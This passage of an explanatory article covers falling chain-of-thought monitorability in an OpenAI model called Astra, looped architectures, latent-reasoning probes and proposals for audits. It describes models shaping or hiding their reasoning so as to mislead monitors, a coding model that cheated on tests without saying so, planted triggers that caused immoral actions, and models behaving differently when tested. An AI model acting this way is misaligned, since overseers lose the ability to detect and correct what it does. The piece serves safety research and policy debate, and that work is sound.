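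A monitor that catches 80 percent of the cheating and clears 90 percent of the honest work scores 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as the monitor and compared the two models at different lengths of reasoning.

| What the monitor can see | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
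| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, the gap mostly closed on three tests but remained on the health questions that included a patient's opinion and on a test of destructive actions. The higher score in the second row only partly reflects an improvement. Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often on two tests, but on two others the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. OpenAI told Axios that it hadn't set out to make Astra write less (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

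The UK AI Security Institute examined Astra's raw reasoning and could generally understand it. But the style was more compressed than Sol's, and more of the phrases had no clear meaning.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. OpenAI calls this controllability and considers it a bad sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so to mislead a monitor. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer, so the answer evidently didn't depend on the written reasoning. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it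 to avoid detection, but it doesn't seem able to hide long reasoning that a task requires.

### Did the loops cause the decline?

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. Tomek Korbak, who was investigating the problem at OpenAI, said the same of the overall fall in monitorability and attributed it to a jump in intelligence. As evidence, he pointed out that over several generations of models, controllability has risen along with the ability to answer without written reasoning. That doesn't rule out the loops as a cause, because they could have improved Astra's ability to answer without written reasoning.

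Mowshowitz doubts that greater capability explains the whole decline, which was larger than earlier trends suggested. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning lowers controllability, but Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. He adds that OpenAI's explanation would be the worst case, because monitoring would keep getting weaker as models improve and there would be no particular mistake to fix.

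Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested loops directly by running the Ouro models with four, six and eight of them. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor judged whether the model's reasoning admitted to relying on it. The model might have found some answers anyway, so the researchers estimated the share of correct answers that were due to the guess:

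*R* = (*a* − *b*) / *a*,

where *a* is the success rate with the guess and *b* the rate without it. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by *R* and capped at 1. If a model succeeds 80 percent of the time with the guess and 20 percent without it, *R* is 0.75. If the monitor flags 60 percent of the correct answers, the score is 0.8.

The table shows scores in percent for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking when the prompt told it to conceal what had influenced its answer.

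| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

On the other five tasks, scores changed little or showed no clear trend. Changes in accuracy didn't explain the drops. But Ouro was trained with four loops, so running it with eight may disrupt its writing in ways that wouldn't affect a model trained with eight. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. The study shows that extra loops can reduce monitorability, but not that they did so in Astra.

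### The dispute over what comes next

According to Hashim, Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, responded to the first report by writing that Astra's design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worried mainly that once a few loops work, a company could keep adding more until its later models reason almost entirely in vectors. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and he said that hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined that work. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, added that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

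Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is limited and that monitorability is declining for reasons unrelated to architecture. He also warned that confused reporting could start a race if competitors wrongly concluded that OpenAI had already given up on readable reasoning. His reply reassured some critics about Astra. Thomas Larsen, a colleague of Kokotajlo's who had called the report "very bad if true", afterwards described the change as minor. But the reply doesn't resolve Greenblatt's main worry, because Astra's successors could be deeper.

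The more loops save, the more tempted companies will be to add them. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computation. If that were typical, competition would quickly push companies towards more loops. But looped models showed no such advantage when researchers matched the amount of computation, so they mostly save memory. Companies would be much more tempted by continuous thoughts if someone got them to work in a large model, since they could replace thousands of written tokens.

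Joshua Achiam of OpenAI questioned whether readable reasoning is worth defending as a principle. He argued that it was always too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety, and that strategies depending on it will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break a useful tool before anything can replace it. Achiam answered that the whole industry shouldn't coordinate around something so brittle. Shavit pointed to research, much of it by OpenAI, that measures when readable reasoning can be relied on.

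Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called written reasoning the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He wasn't very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he thought a slide towards many loops would be very bad.

Achiam may well be right about the long run, and Pachocki also writes that OpenAI can rely on written reasoning less and less. That is a reason to develop other methods, but not to give up written reasoning sooner. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that monitoring based on interpretability would be at least as good within a year. Greenblatt doubted it, and noted that such methods could also become better than reading the written reasoning just because the latter had lost its value.

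### Can a probe find bad intent in a vector?

In *Ulterior Motives*, Sharan Ramjee tested whether a probe can detect misaligned reasoning that never affects the output. Ramjee trained GPT-2 with Coconut's curriculum on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. The prompts could contain two triggers. The first made the model reason immorally but still act morally. The second had no effect alone, but combined with the first, it made the model act immorally.

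| Triggers | Reasoning in training | Moral actions in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | 94.2% |
| First only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Second only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

The probe multiplies each number in a continuous thought by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Ramjee trained it to tell "both" from "second only", where the model's actions differ, then tested it on "first only" and "neither", where the actions look almost the same. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4 percent at the first of six thoughts to 58.3 percent at the sixth. Guessing would score 50 percent. Ramjee interprets this to mean that the model plans the immoral action early and then suppresses it, so a monitor should concentrate on the early thoughts.

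A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detected traces of the first trigger, which would also fade over later thoughts. In both the training pair and the test pair, one side contains that trigger and the other doesn't. A better test would use a different trigger, either one that causes the same immoral reasoning or one that causes none.

Even if the probe did detect intent, an accuracy of 89.4 percent would be far too low for everyday monitoring. If one conversation in 1,000 involved misaligned reasoning, and the probe were equally accurate on good and bad cases, it would usually catch the one real case but also raise about 106 false alarms. Ramjee also notes that GPT-2 is very small and that misalignment which arises naturally may look different from a planted trigger. To train a probe, developers need labelled examples of bad reasoning, which are hard to get for a kind of misbehaviour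 nobody has seen yet.

Decoders that turn vectors into sentences would be easier to use, but they may produce text that is plausible and wrong. SIM-CoT's decoder learns from written solutions to maths problems, so researchers can check its output against the correct steps, but they have no such solution for a hidden plan. Token Assorted's decoder has to fill in details that its codes don't contain. Greenblatt worries about depending on one AI to interpret another's vectors. Mowshowitz adds that people without technical training can read a chain of thought, and that they would be much harder to convince with other methods.

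Pachocki hopes to combine the two approaches, by training monitors that can use a model's internal vectors as well as its text.

### Making written reasoning more informative

Developers can also train a model to write more useful reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps predict what the model does next. For each prompt *x*, the model produces *n* chains of thought and outputs. If output *o* followed chain *z*, the reward is

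*r* = (1/|*o*|) × [log *P*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log((1/*n*) Σ *P*(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where |*o*| is the output's length in tokens and the sum covers all *n* chains. Suppose there are two chains, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If both chains were empty, the output would be equally likely after either and the reward would be zero.

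A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code. To discourage that, the researchers penalise the model when a given chain starts to lead to different outputs. They don't use a monitor's verdicts in training, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular monitor.

They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter reasoning. Its reasoning on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a 0-to-4 scale of completeness and readability. Their method then recovered 56.3 percent of that loss while keeping 80.2 percent of the reduction in tokens. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6 percent of the loss.

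A harder experiment used a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. A monitor reading that reasoning caught 1.4 percent of the cheating before the extra training and 37.4 percent after it, while the false alarm rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Training that just rewarded longer reasoning brought the catch rate to only 3.9 percent. Without the penalty for changing what a chain means, the monitor caught 54.5 percent of the cheating, but its false alarm rate was 20.1 percent.

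These are large improvements, though the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the cheating. The reward doesn't require the text to explain the model's reasons. In the lamp problem, "the answer will be 44" predicts the output perfectly but leaves out the calculation. The method also works only on text, so it can't recover reasoning that a model keeps in continuous thoughts. It might still suit a model like Astra, which became harder to monitor mostly because it wrote less.

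### What could outsiders verify?

Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, using NLS depth as a common measure. Anyone who knows a model's design can recalculate this depth, though it doesn't measure how well the model uses its layers. Outsiders can't check even Pachocki's rough statement about Astra without knowing how many layers and loops it has.

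Published test scores would provide more of the relevant information. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability in their system cards and to document any decision to use an architecture without readable reasoning. OpenAI has since released datasets and code from its tests so that other companies can report comparable results, although some of the tests rely on private data. Such scores show how well a particular monitor did on known tests, but they are weaker evidence about a model that recognises the tests and behaves differently during them.

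People on several sides of the dispute want companies to agree on a limit. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and Korbak hoped that leading companies would commit never to train a large model whose reasoning can't be monitored. OpenAI says it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It hasn't said what that limit is, so nobody could tell if it were crossed. A limit on depth would be easier to enforce than one on monitorability, because a monitorability score depends on the choice of tests and monitor. But it wouldn't stop hidden reasoning from improving through better pretraining, which OpenAI considers a more important cause than depth.

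Outside auditors could check claims that companies don't want to publish. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, compared the argument over Astra to settling questions about a public company's finances on social media instead of auditing its accounts. Pachocki calls for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. With access to the code and training records, an auditor could count the loops, check whether vectors pass from one token to the next, and look for training that puts pressure on the reasoning.

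That would take more access than outside testers had with Astra. The UK AI Security Institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It also relied partly on summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already provides for some of the monitorability reporting the 2025 paper requested, through filings to the EU's AI Office. These filings put companies' claims on record, so the office could question them or compare them with later behaviour. To verify the claims, it would still need its own tests or access to the model.
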